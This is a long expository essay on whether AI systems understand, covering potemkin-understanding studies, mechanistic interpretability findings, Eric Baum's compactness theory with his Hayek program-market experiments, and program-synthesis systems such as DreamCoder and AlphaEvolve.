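How efficiently language models learn depends on whether one counts their training. They need far more text than any person ever reads, but after training they can often pick up a new task from two or three examples. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* distinguishes *crystallised* understanding, which a model acquires in training and keeps, from *fluid* understanding, which it works out on the spot. Researchers often test the fluid kind with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs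 of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Language models long did badly on these puzzles. In December 2024, the organisers reported that a version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 88% on the original set, using a great deal of computation. They have since introduced harder sets.

Learning speed may not matter to whether a found program understands, because speed is a property of the search. Two searches could find the same program, one after ten candidates and the other after ten billion, and the program would be equally good at answering new questions. Lake and colleagues' demand for transfer is different because it concerns what a system can do with what it has learned.

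### A graded scale for algorithms

Reid and Vempala (2024), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, turned Wilkenfeld's 2013 account into a test. They chose algorithms partly to avoid the dispute about whether text alone can convey what words mean. Code can show an algorithm in full, whereas text can only describe a physical object such as a bridge. One of their two algorithms is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. For 24 and 15, dividing 24 by 15 leaves 9, dividing 15 by 9 leaves 6, and dividing 9 by 6 leaves 3. Since 3 divides 6 exactly, the answer is 3.

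The scale has five levels:

| Level | What the person or system can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Get the right answer in simple cases |
| 2 | Show every step |
| 3 | Write the method down as code or exact instructions |
| 4 | Find an example with a given property, or explain the method to a particular audience |
| 5 | Work out what would change if the method or the input were different |

Reid and Vempala point out that a fixed script could pass the first three levels. A script could also answer some questions at the higher levels. One is which number below 55 makes Euclid's method take the most steps when paired with 55. The answer is 34, because 34 and 55 are neighbours in the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, and Euclid's method shrinks such pairs as slowly as possible. A script could find 34 by trying all 54 numbers. Reid and Vempala also ask how the person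 chose the number, which would distinguish someone who knew why the answer is 34 from a script that had tried every number.

They gave the test to students and analysed the answers of 23 who said they understood the algorithm. Scores fell at each successive level. Doctoral students did better than undergraduates at levels 4 and 5, with no clear difference at the lower levels. One would expect this pattern if the scale measures depth of understanding. GPT-4 came close to the doctoral students but scored lower at level 5.

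The models did much worse on one question. It involved an algorithm that finds the greatest possible flow through a network by adding one route at a time, and the task was to give a network in which the algorithm adds exactly six routes. Of nine students, six described six separate routes side by side and the other three didn't try. None of the networks that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o produced needed six, although the same models wrote nearly perfect code. Today's models are far stronger, so this result is weak evidence about them. But a question like this can help distinguish being able to write down a method from being able to think with it.

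### Correct definitions and wrong uses

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines the same separation in a larger study. It starts from the idea that exams work because people's misunderstandings are few and orderly, so a handful of good questions can rule them all out. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly.

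In Mancoridis and colleagues' formal account, an interpretation f of a concept sorts every relevant example or definition into valid and invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a *keystone* if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on all of S must be f* itself. A language model might have an interpretation that no person would have, one that agrees with f* on S but differs from it elsewhere. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

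Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly. When asked whether something was an example of the concept, the models got roughly 27% of the answers wrong, a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing. They also failed 40% of the time at both producing an example that met certain conditions and editing one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at producing examples, failing 23% of the time.

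GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It then correctly answered that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judge what it had produced. On the same kind of scale, GPT-4o scored 0.64 for contradicting itself, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, scored 0.04. The researchers conclude that the failures reflect conflicting notions of the same concept. This fits GPT-4o better than DeepSeek-R1, which rarely contradicted itself but still scored 0.47 for mistakes in recognising examples. Its mistakes look more like a consistent misunderstanding of the concepts.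 Some may be reasonable disagreements with the experts who labelled the examples of psychological bias, which were posts from an internet forum.

The study would be stronger if people had taken the same test. Mancoridis and colleagues rely on examples to argue that nobody who could define these concepts would make such mistakes. Their argument is convincing for "out" and "soft", but less so for deciding whether a stranger's post shows a particular bias.

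The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and the evidence from 2026 comes from different tests. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports on GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and a DeepSeek model reading documents that give familiar words special meanings. In one case, a model answered a question about a contract incorrectly without the contract's definition and correctly with it. So a current model can use a definition it is shown, which is easier than using one it has to recall. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), language models defined concepts such as forgiving, looked for counterexamples and repaired the definitions. The repairs did not lead to steady improvement, and some concepts were much easier to attack than others. Philosophers have long had the same trouble with definitions, so the models' difficulty is weaker evidence of a lack of understanding than a failed rhyme.

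*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) groups the potemkin results with the *reversal curse*, in which a model can name a celebrity's parent but can't name the celebrity when given the parent. It concludes that the models' understanding is real but uneven and tied to the statistics of their training data. The tests so far are stronger evidence that the understanding is uneven than that it is real, because they measure only the models' answers.

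### Reading understanding off the mechanism

Beckmann and Queloz's *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* distinguishes three levels of understanding by the internal organisation that produces a model's answers. *Conceptual understanding* requires one internal feature that stands for a thing under many descriptions. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they forced the feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. *State-of-the-world understanding* requires connections between features that match the facts, as in the Othello network, whose internal board keeps up with changes in the game. *Principled understanding* requires a compact procedure that replaces a store of separate cases. A network trained to add numbers that wrap around at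 113 learned such a procedure.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that this addition procedure meets the main philosophical conditions for explanatory understanding, because it brings many facts under one principle and gives the right answer in new cases. But a student can follow a procedure correctly without knowing why it works. The network adds numbers by adding angles on a circle, and the researchers found nothing in it that represents why this gives the right sum. On Hills's account, at least, the network therefore doesn't understand why its method works.

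Large models use many mechanisms at once, some much better than others. In their 2026 paper, Queloz and Beckmann use this to reply to the potemkin argument. GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and spot the mistake, so it had some mechanism for handling rhyme, even if that mechanism didn't control the writing of the poem. With people, we reasonably expect someone who can explain a task to be able to do it, and in the way they describe. This expectation fails for language models, whose descriptions may not match their methods even when they succeed. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one, although it had relied partly on rough estimates.

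A wrong answer may therefore come from a model that has the right mechanism but fails to use it. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the turns that taxis take through Manhattan. It nearly always chose legal turns but did much worse when the researchers forced it to take detours, and some of its mistakes implied streets that could not exist. They concluded that it was far from recovering the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later found an accurate map in its internal states. On detours, the signal for its current position on the map was too weak, so a wrong junction could override it.

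In other cases a model has a good mechanism, but worse ones override it. Queloz and Beckmann cite a study of bracket matching in which strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised a model's accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. They distinguish the *depth* of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general its mechanisms are, from its *hold*, which is how reliably those mechanisms determine what the model does. It is hard to tell the two apart from a model's answers alone, because a shallow understanding with a firm hold and a deep one with a weak hold both produce patchy results.

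Looking inside a model can also show that a correct answer has a good basis. Researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs to Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, which are a sign of pre-eclampsia. The researchers found evidence that it used this diagnosis to choose the symptom, rather than relying only on which words often occur together. Between the symptoms and the answer, they found a feature for pre-eclampsia, which was not named in the prompt. When they suppressed this feature, the model instead suggested asking about a loss of appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis of a bile duct problem.

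Queloz and Beckmann say that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from mechanisms that mirror the relevant structure of the domain, that the case has activated correctly, and that control the result. They want a concept that helps doctors, judges and engineers decide when to trust a model, and the definition suits that purpose. But a pocket calculator appears to meet it for arithmetic. Its circuits mirror the relations among numbers, every sum activates them correctly, and they alone determine the result. Queloz and Beckmann could accept that the calculator understands arithmetic within a very narrow scope, and we do trust calculators. Anyone who finds it absurd to say that a calculator understands arithmetic will think that they have defined a good reason for trust, and that understanding requires something more.

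## Eric Baum's claim that compact programs understand

Eric Baum, a physicist who turned to computer science, defines understanding a domain as being able to produce programs quickly for whatever new problems come up in it (*Project to Build Programs that Understand*, 2008). "Program" here means any procedure, including a plumber's plan for fixing a leak in a house she has never visited. A calculator can do the sums that show when you will have paid off a loan, but somebody else has to come up with the procedure, and for Baum that is the part that takes understanding.

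On this definition, anything that understands a domain is good at finding programs. Engineers can test for understanding by giving a system new problems and timing its solutions because, unlike some other accounts, the definition doesn't require explanations or consciousness.

### From compactness to meaning

Baum had already set out the argument behind this definition in a 2004 book, *What Is Thought?*. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes the book's own one-sentence summary, which begins: "Semantics is equivalent to capturing and exploiting the compact structure of the world". The argument has roughly four premises:

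1. The world has compact structure, meaning that a few regularities account for a great many facts.
2. A short program that solves a great many problems must exploit this structure, because it is too short to store the answers.
3. When a program exploits the structure of the world in this way, its parts have meaning and the program understands.
4. Evolution found such a program, and the human genome contains it.

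The program in the last premise is the genome, not the brain. NASA's *What is Thought?* (2004), a summary of a talk by Baum, compares the genome to source code and the brain to the executable program. Palermo puts the whole human genome at about 750 megabytes and reports Baum's estimate that the useful part may be only about 10 megabytes. Baum thinks a program this small could build a mind only by reusing its parts, and that parts useful in many situations correspond to real features of the world.

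The growth of a limb shows why a short program might also cope better with new problems. In an animal, muscle cells attach themselves to whatever bone is there, nerves grow until they reach muscles, and blood vessels grow towards cells that are short of oxygen. The genome needs no separate plan for each, and a mutation that lengthens the bone produces a longer limb that works. If engineers specified the bones, muscles, nerves and blood vessels separately, their design would be enormous, and anyone who lengthened a bone would have to change everything else to match.

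### Why a short program should generalise

The premise about short programs has the most mathematical support. In a chapter-by-chapter review in *Cognitive Science*, Barbu (2004) writes that Baum's book makes Occam's razor (the rule that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits) precise in three ways. It measures how flexible a class of programs is, counts the bits in a description, and uses Bayesian probability. The simplest version of the mathematics needs little more than counting.

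Suppose we have 1,000 mushrooms, each labelled edible or poisonous, and a search finds a program of at most k bits that gets all 1,000 right. We want to know how often it will be wrong about other mushrooms. A program that is wrong about a fraction ε of all mushrooms has a chance of (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰ of getting 1,000 random ones right, which is at most e^(−1000ε). There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, so the chance that any program this bad gets them all right is less than 2^(k+1) × e^(−1000ε). If we want this chance to be no more than 1%, we can solve for ε. With 99% confidence,

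error ≤ ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln 100) / 1000

For a program of 200 bits, the limit is about 14%. There are about 3 × 10⁶⁰ programs of this length or shorter, but one that misclassifies 14.4% of mushrooms has only about 3 chances in 10⁶⁸ of getting all 1,000 right. It is therefore unlikely that any program with that error rate or higher would get them all right.

A lookup table that lists the 1,000 mushrooms at 20 bits each takes 20,000 bits. The formula then gives a maximum error of nearly 1,400%, which is no limit. More examples don't help the table, because it grows with them. With 10,000 examples, the limit for the 200-bit program falls to 1.4%, but the table takes up 200,000 bits and still has no guarantee. The program doesn't have to be the shortest possible, as Barbu reports Baum saying, but it must be much shorter than the data. With 1,000 examples, the formula guarantees no better accuracy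 than a coin toss for programs longer than about 710 bits.

The calculation assumes that the new mushrooms come from the same source as the old ones. A program that learned from mushrooms in one forest isn't guaranteed to work in another. This matters for Baum's argument because people can handle problems their ancestors never met, such as chess. Barbu reports Baum's explanation that evolution trained the mind on so many problems that it can now break even chess into separate objects that affect one another. That may be right, but the theorem doesn't support it, because evolution's training examples included no chess positions.

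We must also choose the programming language before seeing the examples. Otherwise we could invent a language after seeing the 1,000 mushrooms, and let the single bit "1" stand for the whole table. The table would then be one bit long, and the formula would wrongly put its error at no more than 0.6%.

Even with that rule, a program can be short in one language and long in another. In Gauthier and Urban's language, the loop for triangular numbers is one symbol shorter than the formula, but adding a symbol for n(n+1)/2 would make the formula shorter. The usual reply is that a program in one general-purpose language will run in any other if we add a translator, so its length changes by at most the length of the translator. A 100,000-bit translator would hardly matter for a genome with 80 million useful bits, but it would make the length of a 200-bit program almost meaningless. The reply therefore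 works better for Baum's claim about minds than for the same claim about small programs found by search.

The theorem limits how often a program gives wrong answers. It has no term for meaning, and the summary of Baum's talk calls the step from accuracy to meaning a conjecture. The computer scientist Tony Hoare was harsher. In his review of the book, *Yes we think, but not like a machine does*, Hoare (2004) praised its explanations of established science but suspected a "yawning gap" between that science and Baum's conclusions.

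### A market of small programs

Baum had already tested whether a search can find programs that exploit compact structure. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a system called Hayek, which evolves a population of small programs, called agents, that buy and sell control of a task. The system is named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices let people coordinate without anyone in charge.

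Their main task was a version of Blocks World, a traditional test problem in AI. There are four stacks of coloured blocks. The first is a pattern that the system can't touch, and the other three hold blocks of the same colours in random order. The system moves one block at a time and has to copy the pattern onto the second stack, then declare that it has finished. It gets a reward only if the whole stack is right, so it gets nothing for 199 correct blocks out of 200. The search has to discover the goal as well as the method, whereas any programmer, as Hoare points out, could see how to write a solution once somebody explained the problem.

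Each agent has simulated money. In each round, every agent tries its moves on a copy of the current position and bids an amount that depends on the result. The highest bidder gets to move. It pays its bid to the previous winner and later receives the next winner's bid, and whoever moves last collects the reward. Suppose three agents bid 2, 5 and 9 in turn and complete a ten-block pattern, which earns a reward of 10. The first agent pays 2 and receives 5, a profit of 3. The second pays 5 and receives 9, a profit of 4. The last pays 9 and receives 10, a profit of 1. If the second agent had instead left the blocks in a mess, the next agent might have bid only 3, and the second would have lost 2. Rich agents produce mutated copies of themselves, and agents that lose too much disappear. The market therefore assigns credit to hundreds of steps although the only reward comes at the end.

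Hayek started from random code. In the best run, after about a week on a desktop computer of the time, it solved almost 90% of problems with patterns of 200 blocks in three colours. Baum and Durdanovic tried several other methods, including genetic programming and a neural network trained by trial and error, and none got beyond eight blocks. Hayek's agents had specialised. A few removed wrong blocks from the second stack, about a thousand added blocks in different ways, and others signalled that the job was finished.

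The rules of the market were essential. When Baum and Durdanovic picked the winner of each auction at random, with better odds for higher bids, the system never solved more than six blocks. When a bug let agents create money, they evolved to exploit the bug and stopped solving problems.

Hoare objected that the experiment was "partly rigged", because the agents could call a built-in function, NumCorrect, that counts how many blocks are already right. The objection is fair for the 200-block result, but the paper also reports runs without the function. In one set of these runs, Hayek evolved an approximation to NumCorrect and solved patterns of about 50 blocks. Hayek consistently discovered the exact function after the researchers added an instruction that chooses at random between two pieces of code, which makes it easier to evolve long expressions in stages. It then learned about a hundred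 times more slowly, because the function took hundreds of instructions to compute instead of one. After a week it could reliably solve only 20 blocks. So the search could acquire this concept for itself, but the experiment also shows that a single addition to the language can greatly change what a search finds in a given time.

Hayek did less well elsewhere. It learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube, then stopped improving. One of its languages couldn't express the idea of a "cubie", one of the small cubes that make up the puzzle, until the researchers added it by hand. In Rush Hour, a puzzle about moving cars out of a jam, its best run could solve nine of the 40 commercial problems at once.

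Baum and Durdanovic conjectured that learning to exploit compact structure is closely related to understanding. Hayek gives this some support, since it trained on small problems and went on to solve much larger ones. But its thousand agents are not a very compact program, given that a person could solve the task in a few lines of code, and this version couldn't handle patterns of every size. A later version in a different language did evolve a general solution. By Baum's later definition of understanding, Hayek understands Blocks World at most. It could quickly assemble a new sequence of moves for a new pattern, but the researchers left open whether anything it learned in Blocks World would help with Rubik's cube.

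*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) revives the idea with language models in place of small programs. It gives agents different written instructions and lets them bid for the right to act, with each winner again paying the previous one. On a set of mathematics problems, a population of agents that could each write only short passages improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run, but averaged 43.9% across runs. A single agent using the same model without those limits scored 51.9%. The market helped the restricted agents, but the experiment is a poor test of Baum's claim about compactness because each agent relied on a language model with eight billion weights.

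### Engineers name the concepts, search builds the modules

Hayek had trouble with Rubik's cube because the next useful piece of code had become too long to find by chance. In his 2008 paper, Baum argued that the two usual routes to a program that understands were both hopeless, then proposed a system called Artificial Genie to get around Hayek's problem.

One approach was to simulate evolution. Palermo quotes the book's calculation of what this would involve. Baum roughly estimated that 10³⁵ creatures led to human beings. With that many trials, a search that tried every program in order of length would get through only the programs of up to about 115 bits. A cleverer search might find the best program of n bits in n⁴ trials. For 80 million bits, that is about 4 × 10³¹ trials, which evolution could have managed. These estimates are rough, and in the 2008 paper Baum put the number of creatures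 at 10⁴⁴, a billion times higher. On either figure, engineers could not hope to match evolution, especially as each creature spent a lifetime interacting with the world.

The other route was to write the program by hand. Baum argued that finding very short programs for a body of data is an NP-hard problem, and nobody knows a method for such problems that stays fast as they grow. He argued that people are no more likely to solve large ones by hand. He also pointed to the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who wrote an impressive program called SHRDLU and later co-wrote a book explaining why nobody could craft a program that understands. Introspection doesn't help much either. Baum thinks people know their own minds much as they know Microsoft Word. They know why they open it and what they expect it to do, but not how its code works.

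This comparison also suggested a solution. If people know when they use a concept and can give examples of it, they can supply the concept and leave a search to find the code, which Baum calls a module. Baum first tried this approach on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse but can't pull them. An engineer might name the concept "stuck box" and mark some examples. An evolutionary search, perhaps a new version of Hayek, would then look for a module that recognises stuck boxes. Later programs could use that module as a single instruction. If the search failed, the engineer could first name a simpler concept, such as "corner", and try again.

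The named concepts could make the search much smaller. With 20 instructions to choose from, there are about 10³⁹ possible programs of 30 steps. If engineers can divide the task into six parts of five steps each, and can tell when each part works, the search has to consider only about 19 million candidates. Nearly all of this reduction comes from knowing where to divide the task, which the concepts provide.

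Baum seems never to have published results from Artificial Genie. Hsu (2009), in *Eric Baum*, reported that Baum had moved to Berkeley to found a company based on his ideas, and that its first project was a world-class program for the board game Go. Other researchers built such programs differently. In 2016 and 2017, versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo that first learned from human games beat the best human players. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and beat its predecessors. Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, then described a system that reproduced the approach and taught itself to beat leading professionals. Both self-taught systems trained a large neural network by having it play against itself, and nobody had to name the concepts it should learn. This weakens the case for Baum's division of labour, at least in games where a computer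 can play millions of practice matches.

### A model that the engineers supply

Artificial Genie was to include a simulation of its domain, which Baum compares to mental imagery. Every module would work by trying actions in the simulation and looking at the results. Baum argues that this is better than reasoning from a list of facts, because a program with a physics simulation can work out what will happen if somebody drops an unfamiliar object, while a list of facts covers only known objects.

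The engineers supply the simulation, which is an internal model in the full sense used in this report. Baum writes that all generalisation comes from exploiting underlying structure "which is provided by the simulation". If so, the search only learns to use the model that makes understanding possible, and doesn't acquire the model itself. The same was already true of Hayek, whose agents tried their moves on an accurate copy of the blocks before they bid.

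*Relevance Based Planning* argues that any intelligent program needs a built-in assumption that the world has causes and spatial structure, so Baum would not see supplying one as cheating. He thinks people have this assumption too, because evolution put it into the genome. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a system can't understand if it was given its model, since the same standard would rule out people. But it doesn't show that a search can produce the model. For that, Baum has to rely on evolution, where no engineer supplied anything.

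### Does evolution understand?

Baum's definition applies to evolution as well as to the minds it produced. In the 2008 paper, he argues that because the genome is so concise, random mutations often change an animal in ways that make sense. One mutation can give a fly a second pair of wings in place of its halteres, the small organs it uses for balance, and another can give it legs in place of antennae. Evolution therefore tries out whole wings and legs instead of meaningless fragments, which lets it solve new problems quickly. Baum concludes that evolution understands what it is doing.

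In a review of Baum's book *What Is Thought?*, Laakso assumed that Baum was speaking figuratively when he said that evolution learns and designs. Baum's later paper makes clear that he means it literally.

Many people will take this conclusion as a reason to reject the definition. Nothing in a population of flies registers what the current problem is. Mutations occur whether the climate is getting colder or a new predator has arrived, and the animals that happen to suit the change leave more offspring. A plumber, by contrast, looks at the leak before making a plan. The fly example also doesn't fully support Baum's claim. The mutation produces something recognisable, but it doesn't solve a problem, because the four-winged fly is worse off without the halteres it needs to balance in flight.

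Baum's best reply is that evolution has become better at evolving. In a passage Palermo quotes, Baum argues that today's genes come from lineages that survived many upheavals, so selection has favoured genomes that can adapt to the next one. Genes such as *ey*, which in effect codes for "build an eye here", let later evolution rearrange useful parts. This suggests that a genome can embody general facts about which changes tend to work. These facts are a kind of knowledge about the domain, acquired by search, even if no part of the genome represents the particular problem a species faces. Barbu still asks what algorithm evolution is supposed to be running, and what evidence shows that it tried so many possibilities.

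How odd the conclusion seems also depends on what counts as "quickly". Bacteria can evolve resistance to a new antibiotic within days, but evolution took billions of years to produce the first animals. Baum doesn't say how fast is fast enough, so we can't use his definition to decide whether evolution understands, and a fast enough computer that tried every program in a small language would count as understanding its domain too. Someone who thinks understanding requires a model could accept everything Baum says about genomes and still deny that evolution understands anything.

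### Compression and speed

Laakso also disputes the link between compactness and meaning. WinZip shrinks computer files by finding compact descriptions of their data, yet nobody thinks it understands what the files are about. Laakso expects Baum to answer that WinZip doesn't compress enough kinds of data into a small enough form, but sees no reason why a better WinZip would understand.

Baum's own summary provides a stronger answer, since it refers to exploiting structure as well as capturing it. WinZip replaces repeated strings of characters with shorter codes, but it can only use the result to restore the file. It can't use a compressed train timetable to plan a journey. On this reading, compression matters because it is evidence that a program has found real structure, but understanding also requires using that structure to solve problems.

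But Hsu, who admires the book, points out that a short description may be impossible to compute with. The basic laws of physics fit on a sheet of paper, but they are no help in designing a jet aircraft. A very short program could play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to the end of the game, but no computer could finish the calculation. The formula for the mushrooms has no term for running time, so this program would be excellent by that measure. Hsu wasn't sure how Baum's theory makes the need for speed precise.

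Baum clearly knew about the problem, since his definition requires programs to be produced rapidly and Hayek taxed its agents for every instruction they ran. Real chess programs look only some moves ahead and then estimate who is winning. Baum notes that a handful of lines of code can do this for a huge number of positions, and he counts it as a case of Occam's razor. Yet such a program works mainly by examining millions of positions, which is what people have in mind when they say that a chess program wins without understanding chess. So a program may be short, generalise well and run fast enough to be useful, and still not understand. Baum could reply that the program can't write new programs when the rules change, but then understanding depends on the ability to deal with new problems, and compactness is only one possible explanation of that ability.

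### Large networks that generalise

If understanding comes from compactness, the success of very large neural networks needs an explanation. The network that learned to add numbers wrapping around at 113 is a small example. It had far more weights than the 12,769 possible sums, yet it learned to answer sums outside its training set. The formula for short programs gives no guarantee for long ones, but it doesn't imply that they will fail.

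Baum was familiar with the question. The Chessprogramming wiki's page *Eric B. Baum* lists *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, a 1988 paper he wrote with David Haussler. Baum could reply that the number of weights overstates a network's complexity. The addition network learned a compact trigonometric method that takes far fewer bits to write down than its weights do.

A network can also compress data without anyone writing down its weights. Suppose two people have the same short training program, which starts them with identical networks, and one wants to send the other a long text. Before each word, both networks predict what comes next, and the sender transmits only enough information to correct the prediction. Both networks then train on the right word. If the network learns well, the corrections take much less space than the text, however many weights the network has. A huge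 network can therefore be part of a very compact description of its data.

This reply keeps the link between compactness and generalisation, but what is compact is now the training program, while the trained network may be enormous. Baum makes the same division between the genome and the brain. He would presumably say that the network, like a brain, can understand even though its weights take up a lot of space. But then we can't tell whether a found program understands from its length alone, because the measurement must also include the search that produced it.

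Large networks are a bigger problem for Baum's claims about what must be innate. He held that children learn words quickly because the genome already gives them the modules that the words name. Barbu wondered how most of our concepts could fit into 10 megabytes of DNA. The book persuaded another reviewer, Bayesian Investor (2004), in *Book Review*, that "truly general-purpose learning machines won't work". In 2020, Palermo still thought that learning language surely required some innate knowledge of objects, numbers and the like, or at least learning these at the same time.

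Language models have since learned to write fluently from a fairly general-purpose starting point, with no built-in modules for objects or numbers. They may well have acquired something like those modules during training, as Palermo allowed. They needed far more language than a child hears, so Baum still has a good explanation of why children learn so fast. But the models' success is strong evidence that a search can find much of what he thought only evolution could supply.

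## Where the knowledge lies when engineers and language models guide the search

The gradient training procedure that produces a language model changes little during a run, so nearly everything it gains ends up in the network. Some other searches change as they go, by storing parts of earlier solutions or training a network to suggest where to look next, and later searches start from these. If what they store amounts to a model of a domain, the search itself might understand something, whether or not the programs it finds do.

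### A library that grows

DreamCoder, a system from 2020, learns in this way. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *DreamCoder*, start it with a simple programming language and typically 100 to 200 related tasks, each defined by a few examples. It then repeats three steps:

1. It tries to solve some of the tasks, using the language, its current library and a neural network that suggests which parts to try.
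2. It looks for pieces that its solutions have in common and adds the most useful ones to the library.
3. It trains the network on the tasks it has solved and on made-up tasks, which it creates by running random programs built from the library.

Two programs can share a piece that comparing their text doesn't reveal. Suppose one task is to double every number in a list and another is to subtract one from every number. DreamCoder's first solutions each go through the list item by item, with the arithmetic in the middle of the code. The shared piece appears only when DreamCoder rewrites both as "apply this function to every item", with the function as a separate input. Each program has about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings, which DreamCoder represents in a graph with about a million nodes. It then adds the shared piece, which programmers call *map*, to the library.

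Roughly speaking, DreamCoder chooses the pieces that make the solutions and the library shortest in total. If a 12-symbol piece occurs in ten solutions, writing it out every time takes 120 symbols, while storing it once and calling it by name ten times takes 22. If the piece occurs only once, storing it takes 13 symbols instead of 12. DreamCoder thus applies Baum's preference for compactness to the solutions it has already found.

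Learned concepts can build on one another. In tasks about lists, DreamCoder learned functions that filter a list and find its maximum, then used both in a function that finds the nth largest number. To find the second largest of 4, 9 and 6, for example, one can find the maximum, 9, keep only the numbers below it, and take the maximum of those, 6. With this function in the library, a short program can sort a list by finding each number in turn, and DreamCoder found such a program in less than ten minutes. In the original language, the same program needs 32 function calls. Ellis and colleagues estimate that trying every program in order would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

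The network instead learns where to look. Adding zero changes nothing, and (1+1)+1 equals 1+(1+1), so a search that tries all these versions wastes time. In one test, only about 2.5% of the programs suggested by the trained network added zero to something, compared with 37% for a simpler network trained in a simpler way. Ellis and colleagues compare the library to an expert's explicit concepts and the network to an expert's sense of which concept fits a problem. On new tasks in drawing pictures and building block towers, DreamCoder solved nearly everything with both the library and the network, but never more than 60% with either one removed.

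DreamCoder also learned some physics. Ellis and colleagues gave it numerical data for 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, and started it with only arithmetic and functions for handling lists. Its best run solved 93% of them, and the average was 84%. It first learned operations on vectors, then a general form of the inverse-square law, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits did not learn the inverse-square law, but the comparison is uneven because DreamCoder received separate data for each law, with the relevant quantities already picked out, while the orbit network received mostly positions.

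The library resembles a model of physics in some ways. Its entry for the inverse-square law captures something true of several forces, outlasts the tasks that led to it and affects what the search tries next. But the entry would waste time on a task about springs, because a spring pulls harder the further it stretches. DreamCoder also has a network that processes the examples before the search begins, whereas nothing in a population of flies registers the current problem. DreamCoder typically solved a new task in about 15 seconds, so by Baum's definition it understands these domains.

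But the library can't predict where a planet will go until the search has assembled a program that does the calculation. It represents which pieces of program tend to be useful, which is more knowledge about how to build models of a domain than a model itself. People also guided much of the search. Engineers had to name the concepts for Baum's Artificial Genie, while DreamCoder's engineers only had to choose the tasks. But those tasks had to range from easy to hard and require the same concepts throughout, and choosing them well takes some idea of those concepts.

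### When a language model writes the library

*Procedural Content Metageneration via Program Search and Continual Abstraction Discovery* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2026) tries a growing library of functions in a search where a language model proposes the programs. The programs generate levels for four computer games: Sokoban, Zelda, Dangerous Dave and Lode Runner. A program scores well if its levels are playable, good by the benchmark's standards and different from one another. From the eighth generation of the search, and every five generations after that, the language model reads the best quarter of the programs and extracts functions into the library for later programs to call.

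The researchers ran the search 160 times, with and without the growing library, and with and without a set of functions that people had written in advance. The growing library raised the average final score in all eight comparisons. If the library made no difference, all eight differences would have the same sign with probability 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008. The individual results are less certain. When programs could call the human-written functions, the library helped most in Lode Runner, and its effect in the other three games was not statistically significant. Without those functions, the gain in Lode Runner was small. Growing a library also takes extra calls to the language model, and the researchers didn't test the parts of the method separately, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from reusing functions.

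Separate runs often arrived at the same functions. Of the 80 runs with a growing library, 28 produced a function that checks whether a position is inside the grid, and 24 produced one that makes sure a level has exactly one player. Nearly every level has to meet both conditions, so the libraries do contain facts about the domain. However, human code probably includes many such functions, and a language model trained on it may have reproduced them from that training. A function that puts an enemy next to a piece of gold in Lode Runner looks more like something the search learned about a particular game.

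The libraries also reflect how programs are scored. In Dangerous Dave, levels looked more alike with the growing library than without it. Siper and colleagues think this is because the measure of variety covered only the route a player takes, so a program could score well with levels that looked nearly the same.

### AlphaEvolve and its two modes

AlphaEvolve depends even more on what its language models have already learned. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the familiar loop, in which language models rewrite some of the better programs in a population and an evaluator scores the results. The user supplies the evaluator and can add advice. FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system from 2023, evolved one short function at a time and used millions of samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of hundreds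 of lines and often needs only a few thousand samples.

A mathematician looking for an object, such as a network with certain properties, could search for it directly or search for a program that produces it. Searching for a program has an advantage if the best objects have short descriptions in code and the many mediocre ones don't. But each call to a language model is slow, while a conventional search can check millions of objects quickly. Georgiev and colleagues therefore mostly used a *search mode*, in which each program is itself a search that might have 100 seconds to improve on the best object found so far. Early programs tend to explore widely, and later ones tend to make fine adjustments. The final object may be excellent, but the chain of programs that led to it is hard to interpret.

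In *generalizer mode*, a program has to produce an answer for any size n, and its score depends on how well it does across many sizes. This rewards a general rule, like a loop that computes the triangular numbers, whereas search mode needs a good answer for one size, like a single entry in a table of those numbers.

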